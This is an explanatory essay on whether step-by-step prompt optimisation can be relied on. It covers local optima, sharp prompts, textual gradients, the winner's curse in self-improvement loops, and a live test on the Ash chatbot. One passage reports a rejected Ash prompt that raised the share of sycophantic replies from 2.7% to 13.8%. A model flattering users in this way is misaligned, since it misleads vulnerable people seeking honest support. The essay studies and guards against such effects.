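A person who accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, even where similar prompts tend to have similar scores. How often this happens depends on which edits the person is willing to try, and how much it matters depends on how far the local optima fall short of the best prompt.

### Optima depend on the allowed edits

Suppose a prompt with four examples scores 70 in the order ABCD. Swapping two adjacent examples gives BACD, ACBD or ABDC, which score 65, 66 and 68, so ABCD is a local optimum if only these swaps are allowed. But if DABC scores 80, and moving the last example to the front also counts as one step, ABCD is no longer a local optimum. With the same scores, whether a prompt is a local optimum depends on which prompts count as its neighbours.

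Allowing more edits can remove local optima but never create them, because a prompt that beats all its neighbours in the larger set also beats those in the smaller one. If neighbouring scores are unrelated, a prompt with *k* neighbours is the best of the *k* + 1 with probability 1/(*k* + 1), so the expected number of local optima is the number of prompts divided by *k* + 1. With swaps of adjacent examples, each of the 40,320 orders of eight examples has 7 neighbours, and the expected number of local optima is 5,040. If one example can move to any position, each order has 49 neighbours and the expected number falls to about 806. However, a search may then have to test 49 orders instead of 7 to confirm that it has reached a local optimum.

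A language model that rewrites prompts usually takes much larger steps. The simplest optimiser Zhu and colleagues tested tells the rewriting model to keep what works, but also invites it to restructure sections, add worked examples or "take a completely different angle". Such a program can still improve a prompt that no single-word change would improve. However, nobody can list all the rewrites a model might produce, so a program that stops finding improvements has not necessarily reached a local optimum. If 5% of possible rewrites are improvements, a round of three candidates contains none of them 86% of the time, and ten rounds in a row contain none 21% of the time.

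Local optima are easier to find when the edits are small and simple. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) improve prompts by deleting one token at a time and keeping each deletion that raises accuracy on held-out items. The resulting prompts often read like gibberish. Cutting a request for step-by-step reasoning down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

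When Wang and colleagues tried deleting tokens in random orders on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, separate runs ended at prompts with very different accuracy in classifying sentences as subjective or objective. But the program could not restore a deleted token, so these prompts are local optima only with respect to deletion, and putting one token back might have improved some of them. They also found that it helped to accept slightly harmful deletions, as long as the score stayed above a threshold such as 96% of the best so far.

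### Are good prompts plentiful?

Getting stuck in a local optimum matters less if most local optima are nearly as good as the best prompt. In *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024) argue that good local optima are common, whereas the global optimum is rare and not worth searching for. They sampled 300 prompts for each of several tasks, embedded them, and reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. They found few prompts with close to 100% accuracy but many above 50%, which they count as local optima.

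An accuracy above 50% does not make a prompt a local optimum, and Hu and colleagues did not check whether each prompt beat its neighbours. The peaks in their plots are also weak evidence. If 300 prompts had unrelated scores and you compared each with its five nearest neighbours, you would expect 50 peaks by chance. The plots also use t-SNE projections, which distort distances. When Hu and colleagues plotted the same prompts with two embeddings, the number of good peaks changed even though the prompts' scores were the same.

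Their search program, ZOPO, provides better evidence. It starts with a pool of candidate prompts and estimates, from the scores of nearby tested prompts, the direction in which accuracy rises. If **z**ₜ is the current prompt's embedding, **μ**ₜ the estimated slope and *η* the step size, the next prompt is

**z**ₜ₊₁ = P(**z**ₜ + *η* **μ**ₜ),

where P picks the candidate closest to that point. When the estimate is too uncertain, the program tests more of the current prompt's neighbours first.

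With 165 tests per task, ZOPO matched or beat four other methods on 14 of 20 tasks. A second version of ZOPO, for which ChatGPT wrote the candidates in the same way as for APE, beat APE on 17 tasks and did worse on one. Hu and colleagues describe APE as resampling without a specific optimisation method. ZOPO did clearly worse with a random embedding. These results suggest that the scores of nearby prompts are a useful guide, though each result is an average of only three runs and some varied widely.

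A local search can still end far below the best available prompt. At finding the odd word out, ZOPO reached 32%, while INSTINCT, a global search that generated its prompts in the same way, reached 70%. ZOPO also scored only 26% at naming the second letter of a word, but that low score seems to have come from its pool of candidate prompts, because the version with ChatGPT's candidates scored 97%.

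Random search tests more directly how common good prompts are. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) drew 32 random sets of three examples from the model's own correct answers to validation questions. They kept the set with the highest validation accuracy and measured it on separate test items. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Google's PaLM 2 scored 60.3% with a simple instruction and no examples, and 71.2% with the chosen set. The best of four instruction optimisers reached 68.1% with no examples and 70.8% with randomly chosen ones.

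The best of 32 random sets typically ranks in about the top 3%, so random search succeeds after 32 draws only if good sets are not very rare. Its success does not show how many good sets are local optima, so Wan and colleagues' other search method is more informative about the landscape. That method starts with eight random sets. In each of three further rounds, it tests eight versions of the best set so far, each with one example replaced. Across ten combinations of model and instruction method, the two searches always scored within 1.8 points of each other, and the one that made small changes scored 0.35 points higher on average.

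The searches were too short for this near tie to show that small steps are useless. Suppose every example adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others, and there is no noise. A small-step search with four rounds of eight would then end roughly 2.5 standard deviations above an average set, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32 random sets. Random search on PaLM 2 with the simple instruction gained 4.3 points over a randomly chosen set, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Even on this ideal landscape, small steps would therefore beat random search by a little less than 1 point.

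Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, replaced "Answer:", the text between a review and its label, with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They scored 160 such strings on 64 training items and tested the best one separately. For six open models, its average accuracy over nine classification tasks was within 2.4 points of OPRO's. OPRO shows a language model the earlier prompts and their scores and asks for a better one. It also tried up to 160 candidates, so using past results improved its accuracy little.

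The same paper reports that a random string has about a 40% chance of beating "Answer:". That figure is an average over four models and three ways of generating strings, all on one task, AGNews. "Answer:" is also a weak baseline, since the larger of two GPT-2 models scored only 46.5% with it on that task. If the strings and "Answer:" were equally good, noise alone would put about half of the strings ahead.

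On arithmetic problems, the best random string averaged 47.3%, compared with 37.8% for all the random strings. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 items, and Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen and evaluated the strings on the same items. If 160 strings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 16 points above average by chance, so this 9.5-point gain is not evidence that any string was better. The classification results are more reliable because the final test used different items from those used to choose the strings.

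### Sharp and flat optima

Random strings that score well on one dataset can do badly on a similar one. The best string for GPT-2 on SST-2 scored 85.9% on that dataset but 43.8% on another set of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%. "Answer:" scored over 80% on both. The solved example in the prompt also differed between the two tasks, so the string may not have been the only cause of the drop, but two prompts with similar scores can differ in how well they withstand a change.

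*Beyond Magic Words* calls a prompt sharp if a slight rewording can greatly increase its error. The idea comes from neural network training, where parameter settings with good neighbours tend to work better on new data. Let *L*(*p*) be the average loss of prompt *p*, such as its error rate, and let *B*(*p*, *ρ*) be the prompts within a distance *ρ* of it in meaning. The sharpness-aware loss is the worst loss in that neighbourhood:

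*L*_S(*p*, *ρ*) = max *L*(*p*′) over all *p*′ in *B*(*p*, *ρ*).

The difference *L*_S(*p*, *ρ*) − *L*(*p*) measures how sharp the prompt is. Suppose one prompt has an error rate of 10% and its worst paraphrase has 40%, a difference of 30 points, while another prompt has 14% and its worst paraphrase has 17%, a difference of 3 points. An ordinary optimiser selects the first prompt, and a sharpness-aware one selects the second.

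The paper's program, TARE, cannot test every paraphrase, so it estimates the worst case from a few. Each of its 12 rounds goes as follows:

1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, with instructions to preserve its intent.
2. The program tests them on three training items and picks the worst.
3. An optimiser model reads the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, both sets of losses and written feedback on the paraphrase's results, and proposes a revised prompt.
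4. The program samples paraphrases of the current and revised prompts, and selects the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
5. It accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase does at least as well as the old one on separate validation items.

A variant called ATARE divides the prompt into constraints, method and style. It changes the constraints, such as the required answer format, only slightly, and changes the style more.

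With three items per batch, the choice of the worst paraphrase is very noisy. If a prompt and its three paraphrases are all 85% accurate and their errors are independent, at least one paraphrase will produce an error in 77% of batches and may look worse than the original. The paraphrases may also change more than wording. In one of the paper's examples, the reworded prompt leaves out the instruction to think step by step.

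ATARE scored higher than TextGrad, which revises prompts using written feedback, in 36 of 40 combinations of task, tested model and optimiser model, and tied in the other four. The average gain was 3.6 points. Three of the four tasks had only 100 test items, so many of the individual gains could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them because ATARE never scored lower.

According to *Beyond Magic Words*, the resulting prompts keep their accuracy under paraphrasing, but its main results cover only the final prompts as written, so they don't test this claim directly. The gains could also come from additional testing, because each round tries about nine paraphrases and checks the outcome on validation items. Using only one or two paraphrases lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that finding the very worst paraphrase is not essential.

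Noise can also make a prompt look sharp. A prompt that wins a search often has a lucky score, so its paraphrases will tend to score lower even if they are just as good. Retesting the winner on new items would distinguish luck from sharpness. Someone who will always use exactly the same prompt has less reason to avoid a truly sharp one than someone who expects to revise it or move it to another model.

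### Does successful evolution imply a rugged landscape?

Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, alters or combines the best ones, and discards the weakest. It has a reputation for coping with local optima, and *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* describes it as more effective on highly rugged landscapes. But its success on prompts is not enough to show that prompt landscapes are rugged.

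Evolutionary search also works on smooth landscapes, so its success does not show that a landscape is rugged. On a completely rugged landscape, the scores of neighbouring prompts are unrelated. An altered copy of a good prompt is then no better on average than a random prompt, so evolutionary search has no advantage over random sampling.

Wang and colleagues deleted tokens from prompts, generating 1,000 pruned prompts by random search and 1,000 by evolution, and counted how many beat the average result of their hill-climbing method. Evolution produced more, and random search's relative success rate fell towards zero as the original prompts grew longer. They attribute this to a landscape with many peaks and few good prompts. That may be right, but evolution's advantage also implies that good prompts tend to be similar to other good prompts. The result also limits what we can conclude from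 the random strings, because good prompts can be common among short separators and very rare among the pruned versions of a long prompt.

Successful evolutionary search can also consist mostly of small improvements. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models as generators of new candidates in the same evolutionary program. Stronger optimisers made frequent small gains and gradually concentrated on one region. Weaker ones drifted between distant regions and made occasional large gains, followed by long periods without any. The novelty of a model's proposals, meaning how much they differed from earlier ones, did not predict its final result. Novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the search stayed concentrated.

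This looks more like climbing a slope than jumping between peaks, but only two of the eight tasks were prompt optimisation. The others included route planning and designing packing rules. How often a run improved its best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's initial ability did, but part of that relationship is arithmetic, since a run that improves more often will usually end higher.

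Zhu and colleagues compared three search strategies on the tasks whose landscapes they measured. In their "random" search, a model revises the current best prompt based on its errors, so this is not random sampling. The genetic version also combines pairs of prompts. In SAGE, the agent-guided version, several agents analyse the errors with code before writing new prompts. The table gives each strategy's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

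| Strategy | Formula | FiNER | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| Random | 85.5 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Genetic | 85.5 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| Agent-guided | 86.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 |

All three strategies improved greatly on the original prompt, by 18 points or more on Formula, but they differed from one another by at most 1.8 points. Different strategies did best on Formula and AppWorld, the two tasks that Zhu and colleagues call rugged. The researchers conclude that the best strategy depends on the structure of the errors and that ruggedness alone does not predict it. In their account, deep analysis of chains of reasoning errors helps on Formula, while simpler search is enough for AppWorld's procedural mistakes.

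The differences are too small to support that explanation. Agent-guided search won on Formula by the equivalent of two test items out of 200, and genetic search won on AppWorld by the equivalent of one out of 168. If two equally good prompts score differently on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points on Formula and 2.4 on AppWorld. Averaging over three runs reduces this error only partly, because every run uses the same test items.

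The comparison also does not show that ruggedness is irrelevant. Genetic search matched random search on Formula, beat it by 1.8 points on AppWorld and trailed it by 1.3 points on FiNER, the smooth task. Evolution would produce this pattern if it helped more on rugged landscapes, but chance is just as likely an explanation. The three strategies are also very similar, since all are forms of hill climbing and all can rewrite large parts of a prompt at once. With two parents and three candidates per round, genetic search makes only one candidate by combining prompts and the other two by revising a single prompt.

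The training scores suggest that local optima were not the main obstacle on some tasks, since a search can escape them and still end with a worse prompt. Agent-guided search reached the highest training accuracy on FiNER and AppWorld, but another strategy did better on each task's test items. On FiNER, the agent-guided search kept lengthening its prompts by adding rules for particular errors, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its weaker test result to overfitting.

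## Can step-by-step refinement be relied on?

Even where a series of small improvements leads to a good prompt, someone has to choose each edit and judge whether it helped. That is easier if they can predict an edit's effect. Any gain they measure must also be real and last once the prompt is in use.

### Foreseeing the effect of an edit

Many automatic optimisers ask a language model what is wrong with the current prompt and then have it fix the fault. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, call such criticism a textual gradient. In neural network training, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the error fastest, so a short enough step in the opposite direction lowers it. Step-by-step refinement would have a firm basis if small enough edits guided by written criticism also lowered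 the error.

Their program, ProTeGi, works in rounds:

1. It runs the current prompt on 64 training items and collects the errors.
2. For each group of four errors, a language model gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. The model rewrites the prompt to deal with each reason, and paraphrases every new version twice.
4. The program tests a sample of the candidates, spending more tests on those that are doing well, and carries the best four into the next round.

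On four classification tasks, ProTeGi's prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the starting prompts, but only 3.9% higher than prompts from a search that paraphrased without criticism. Roughly three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the criticism. Some of the criticism also led to bad edits. One starting prompt told the model to answer "Yes" if a statement was a lie. After a criticism that this prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases, the rewrite told the model to answer "Yes" if the statement was true, which reversed the labels.

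Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy directly. Let *θ* be the prompt, *ŷ* the model's answer and *L* the evaluation of that answer. Asking a model how the answer should change plays the part of ∂*L*/∂*ŷ*. Asking how the prompt should change to produce the better answer plays the part of the chain rule,

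∂*L*/∂*θ* = (∂*ŷ*/∂*θ*)(∂*L*/∂*ŷ*),

and rewriting the prompt plays the part of the step *θ*′ = *θ* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*θ*. The analogy leaves the step size *α* undefined.

The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about which characters are telling the truth. Each run revised the prompt ten times, using three training questions each time. Some runs kept every revision. Others generated three versions at each step and kept the best one only if it scored higher than the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

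In some runs, Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers to the training questions with wrong ones. A gradient calculated from wrong answers would point in the wrong direction, but accuracy on the test questions didn't fall significantly in any of 12 comparisons. Nor did 100 revisions fit the prompts to the wrong answers. Six of the comparisons had only five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect, so most of the evidence comes from the other six, which had 30 runs per condition. Those six make a large drop in accuracy unlikely but could easily have missed a small one.

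Leaving the answers out lowered accuracy on Web of Lies in the runs that accepted every revision. Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly picks up general advice, such as reasoning in steps or keeping within a length limit, and rarely learns from individual questions. A wrong answer still shows what form an answer should take, which may be why it did less harm than no answer.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies improved accuracy with a false statement. It told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers, though in some of them it is impossible to tell whether a character is honest. The instruction came from another model's mistaken evaluation of a puzzle, but it helped because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often and the instruction ruled that answer out.

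A follow-up experiment on the same puzzles varied the number of prompt versions written at each step. Writing five versions and choosing the best on validation questions significantly improved on accepting every revision, but writing one version and checking it on those questions did not. The checking seems to have helped mainly by giving the optimiser more chances to find a good prompt, and less by blocking bad ones, as one would expect when a single edit's effect is hard to predict.

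Criticism still has some value. In the same study, asking the model to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning gave no significant improvement. Asking it to improve the prompt without seeing any results helped on two of the three tasks, and feedback from training questions usually helped more. *STEVE* (2026) reports that one round of feedback on failed cases clearly raised accuracy, while feedback on correctly handled cases sharply lowered it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the wrong-answer experiment, because most replies look like failures when the answer key is wrong, so the optimiser always has something to fix.

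Some of the variation between edits is systematic. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* analysed about 20,000 records of prompts' results on individual questions, and found that failures depended on the combination of edit and task. Edits that helped on one benchmark often failed on another. A person might therefore learn which kinds of edit tend to suit a kind of task, but still be unable to predict how a particular rewording will perform.

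Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tried to predict whether a model would correctly answer a particular rewording of a question. They took 11,469 trivia and multi-step questions, had two small open models reword each one nine times, and recorded which versions the models answered correctly. They then tested several methods of predicting this from a version's text, and the best was right 66% of the time on the trivia questions and 71% on the multi-step ones.

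The precision and recall that Razavi and colleagues report imply that only about 11% of the multi-step prompts got a correct answer, so always predicting failure would be right about 89% of the time, which is better than the 71%. On the trivia questions, always predicting failure would be right slightly more than half the time, and the best method beat that. But it may have done so by recognising hard questions, which is easier than recognising good wordings of the same question. The models themselves were poor at predicting whether they would answer correctly. Llama 3.1 predicted that it would get almost every trivia question right, but it got less than half right.

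Razavi and colleagues also found that rewordings closer to the original were more likely to get a correct answer, and that the results for these rewordings were easier to predict. Some of the more distant rewordings changed the question. One rewording of "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" asked for a "geographical location" instead of a city, and the model's answer, "Sudan's confluence", was marked wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum.

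### Is the measured gain real?

If people can't predict which edit will work, they have to try several and keep the one with the best score. Because scores are noisy, the best score is often partly luck and overstates how good the edit is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose four rewrites are exactly as good as the current prompt, but each gives a different outcome on a fifth of the items. On a test of 16 items, each measured gain has a standard error of √(0.2/16), or 11 points. Suppose half of this variance comes from luck in the current prompt's score, which affects all four comparisons equally. The luck specific to each rewrite then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/16), or 7.9 points. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring rewrite will on average appear about 8 points better than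 the current prompt. With 256 items, this false gain shrinks to 2 points.

A loop that keeps only higher-scoring rewrites can therefore make the prompt worse. If every rewrite in this example were truly 2 points worse than the current prompt, the highest-scoring of the four would still beat it on about three quarters of fresh 16-item tests. Zhu and colleagues write that accepting only strict improvements ensures that the prompt never regresses, but this is true only of the measured score.

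In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 items the loop had never used. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

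The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction was often a real improvement. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they were meant to replace. For the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so later generations added little and sometimes reduced it. Melcer and colleagues also saw accuracy level off early. They contrast this with the older optimiser OPRO, whose prompts kept improving over many steps, and suggest that newer models write a fairly complex prompt at the first attempt. With such models, much of the apparent step-by-step refinement may be a single large improvement followed by random variation.

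The overstatement matters most when the starting prompt is already good, because there is less real improvement to find. The table gives Hu and Tang's results, in percentage points, for two such cases: their own loop and the evolutionary optimiser GEPA, which started from its own best earlier result. TREC here is a version of the question-sorting task with 50 question types.

| Method | Task | Selection items | Reported gain | Real gain |
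|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop | TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop | Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop | Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The reported gains are scores that the methods use to choose prompts, so they are biased upward. GEPA's published results avoid this bias because they come from separate test sets. But a separate test set doesn't prevent the bias if it is also used to choose among prompts. Pryzant and colleagues kept four prompts at the end of each ProTeGi run and reported the highest test score among them.

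A larger selection set brought reported gains closer to true gains but did not always produce better prompts. With 256 items instead of 16, the smaller Qwen2.5 model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points on TREC but did not rise detectably on GSM8K. GEPA's true gain didn't grow with the selection set either, possibly because testing each candidate on fewer items let it try about ten times as many candidates.

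One proposed remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting an edit. *PACE* (2026) reports that between 30% and 100% of the edits accepted by small Qwen2.5 models were not real improvements, and that a sequential statistical test cut the share to almost zero. But a strict test also rejects real improvements. When Hu and Tang required statistical significance with 16 items, the loops ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC than loops that accepted any apparent improvement. None of the rules in their main study reliably improved the final prompt.

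The simpler rule may do better than expected because chance has often inflated the current prompt's score too. When a loop reuses the same items, that inflated score is hard to beat, which blocks some bad edits. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they didn't isolate it as the cause.

Optimisers can also fail to improve accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared six optimisers on chess puzzles in 141 runs with eight models. Two of them, including the widely used MIPROv2, made the models less accurate more often than not.

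### Choosing with a handful of examples

The problem is older than automatic optimisers. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers were praising models for learning a task from a few examples while using many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They asked how well someone could choose a prompt using only those few examples, a setting they called true few-shot learning.

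The study tested nine models, from small versions of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 factual relations, such as where a person was born. Each relation had five labelled examples and about 12 candidate prompts. To score a candidate, the researchers hid one example, put the other four in the prompt, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the hidden answer. They repeated this for every example and averaged the results over all 120 orders, so that the choice of prompt didn't depend on a lucky order.

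The prompts this method picked were better than the average candidate, but they closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best. For most of the models, the chosen prompt beat the average on a given relation only about 56% of the time. In about 27% of cases, the chosen prompt was around 13 points less accurate than an average prompt. Going from 5 examples to 40 did not clearly help.

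These models are old and the candidates were simple sentences, so the exact figures may not apply today, but the statistical difficulty still does. Someone who tries a new wording on five or ten inputs and likes the results has learned little about whether it is better, unless the difference is very large.

### Eight rounds on a live chatbot

Zhu and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem when they used SAGE to improve the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user message. They measured success by next-day retention, the share of users who come back the day after. Three of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which runs Ash.

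In each of eight rounds, SAGE analysed recent conversations and wrote new versions of the prompt. Clinicians reviewed the new versions, and one to three of them then ran alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours, with users assigned at random. The team adopted the version with the largest gain, as long as it didn't do worse on checks for safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In round three no version beat the current prompt, so the team kept it. The chance that the new prompt was better passed the team's 95% threshold only in rounds five and eight.

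Multiplying the seven observed gains together gives a total of 29.4%. That figure suffers from the winner's curse, because each round contributes the score that won it. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues used shrinkage, which pulls each result toward the average of all the tested versions and pulls noisier results further. If *δ* is the observed gain and *s* its standard error, the adjusted gain is

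*μ* + *b*(*δ* − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *μ* is the average true effect of a new version and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects. From 19 tested versions, Zhu and colleagues estimated *μ* at 1.02% and *τ* at 1.88%. Round one had an observed gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, so

*b* = 1.88²/(1.88² + 5.00²) = 0.124,

and the adjusted gain is 1.02 + 0.124 × (5.91 − 1.02) = 1.63%. The test was so noisy that the estimate keeps only an eighth of the difference between this result and the average.

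| Round | Standard error | *b* | Observed gain (%) | Adjusted gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.12 | 5.91 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 0.32 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 0.15 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.37 | 5.12 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 2.42 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 2.16 | 0.43 | 3.09 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.27 | 6.53 | 2.53 |

The adjusted gains compound to a total gain of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%. Several rounds together can therefore provide reasonable evidence of progress even when each provides little alone, because errors in different rounds partly cancel.

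The interval is probably too narrow because it treats *μ* as known. More than half of the 13.2% comes from *μ* alone, since seven gains of 1.02% compound to 7.4%. With 19 versions and a typical standard error of 3%, the estimate of *μ* is uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points. Including that uncertainty would widen the interval to roughly 1% to 27%. If the average version had no effect, the same calculation would give a total gain of about 7.6%.

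The total is also reliable only if gains from early rounds last through all the later changes. Testing this would require keeping some users on the original prompt throughout, but the company has a policy against giving users a prompt it believes is worse. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation.

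### Does the gain last?

A real improvement on one set of items may not carry over to others. Pryzant and colleagues used 50 development examples per task and found that test performance peaked after about three rounds. They attribute this to overfitting or a local optimum. *STEVE* also reports that accuracy first rose, then fell as the optimiser kept working on hard examples.

Melcer and colleagues, however, found no overfitting in 100 revisions based on 30 training questions. The results may differ because of what the optimiser adds to the prompt. A long list of rules for particular errors can encode individual training items, as happened when SAGE's prompt for FiNER kept growing, but general advice about how to reason can't.

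Changing the model can also undo a gain. An example order that works for one model often fails on another, and instructions can also stop working when the model changes. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic recently cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, by 80%, and lists of things not to do can make the latest models' work worse. Such a list may have helped the model it was written for.

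Some edits improve or preserve the measured score but damage something else. In the fourth round on Ash, one candidate prompt was meant to make the chatbot's replies briefer. Its effect on retention was acceptable, and it had slightly fewer safety violations than the current prompt. But the share of sycophantic messages rose from 2.7% to 13.8%, and the team rejected it. For the other two candidates in that round, the share was between 2.2% and 2.4%.

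This looks like an abrupt change in a property that nobody was optimising, though the edit may have been more than one small change, and the automatic detector that counted sycophantic messages could mistake a short, agreeable reply for a sycophantic one. Still, a team that tracked only retention would have had no reason to reject the prompt. Retention does not require flattery, since the version that won the next round, "Honest over agreeable", produced one of the two gains that were convincing on their own.

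Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from April 2026, in which the company added two sentences to the system prompt to make a new model less wordy. They limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so the company released the change. After users complained about Claude Code, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

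A 3% drop is small compared with the swings in older experiments, and two other faults contributed to the complaints. The case still matters because the developers had tested the edit and their tests missed the harm. Anthropic says the instruction lowered coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have been enough. It also notes that the new model's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so a limit that seems to affect only style may have removed text the model needed for its work.

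Even a small edit to one section of a prompt can affect how the model handles another, because the model reads the whole prompt each time. In *Local Prompt Optimization*, Jain and Chowdhary (2025) have a model mark spans of at most five words in the prompt and change only those. This improved three existing optimisers by an average of 1.5% on mathematics problems, and improved results on an 8,000-token production prompt by 6%. They say that local editing prevents losses in the parts of the task that the edit doesn't concern, but they report only the overall gain on that prompt. They also acknowledge overfitting, with development scores sometimes close to 99%.

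### A test procedure

These results suggest a way to refine a prompt without relying on the smooth-landscape assumption:

1. Before editing, list the properties that the prompt must preserve, such as safety, honesty and a readable format, and decide how to measure each one. Ash's brevity edit would have passed a test of retention alone.

2. Divide the labelled items into three sets. Use one to study errors, another to choose between prompts, and keep the third as an audit set that plays no part in either.

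3. Run the current prompt twice on the same items. If many outcomes change between the runs, average several answers per item before comparing prompts.

4. Write several substantially different candidates, since no one can reliably pick the best in advance. Test them on the same items as the current prompt. If two prompts have different outcomes on a share *q* of the items, detecting a true difference of *d* takes about 8*q*/*d*² items, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. With *q* at 0.2, a 10-point gain takes about 160 items. With *q* at 0.1, a 3-point gain takes about 900. With only 20 items and a *q* of 0.2, a gain would have to be about 28 points to be reliably detectable, but two prompts that differ on a fifth of the items can't be more than 20 points apart. A test that small can't reliably detect any gain between such prompts.

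5. Score the original prompt and the winner on the audit set, and report that difference with its standard error. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 such items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Resolving gains of a few points would take several hundred items. An audit set that influences further edits becomes another selection set, so the next audit needs new items.

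6. Check the listed properties, and remove the new lines one at a time to see which of them matter. Test the complete prompt as well, because edits can interact.

7. Try a few harmless variants of the winner, such as another example order, a different separator and a close paraphrase. A large drop reveals a cliff nearby, which matters if other people will edit the prompt or if a program will fill in parts of it.

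8. Release the new prompt to a small share of users first, with the old one running alongside. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, and include a much shorter prompt among the candidates, because some of the old instructions may no longer help.
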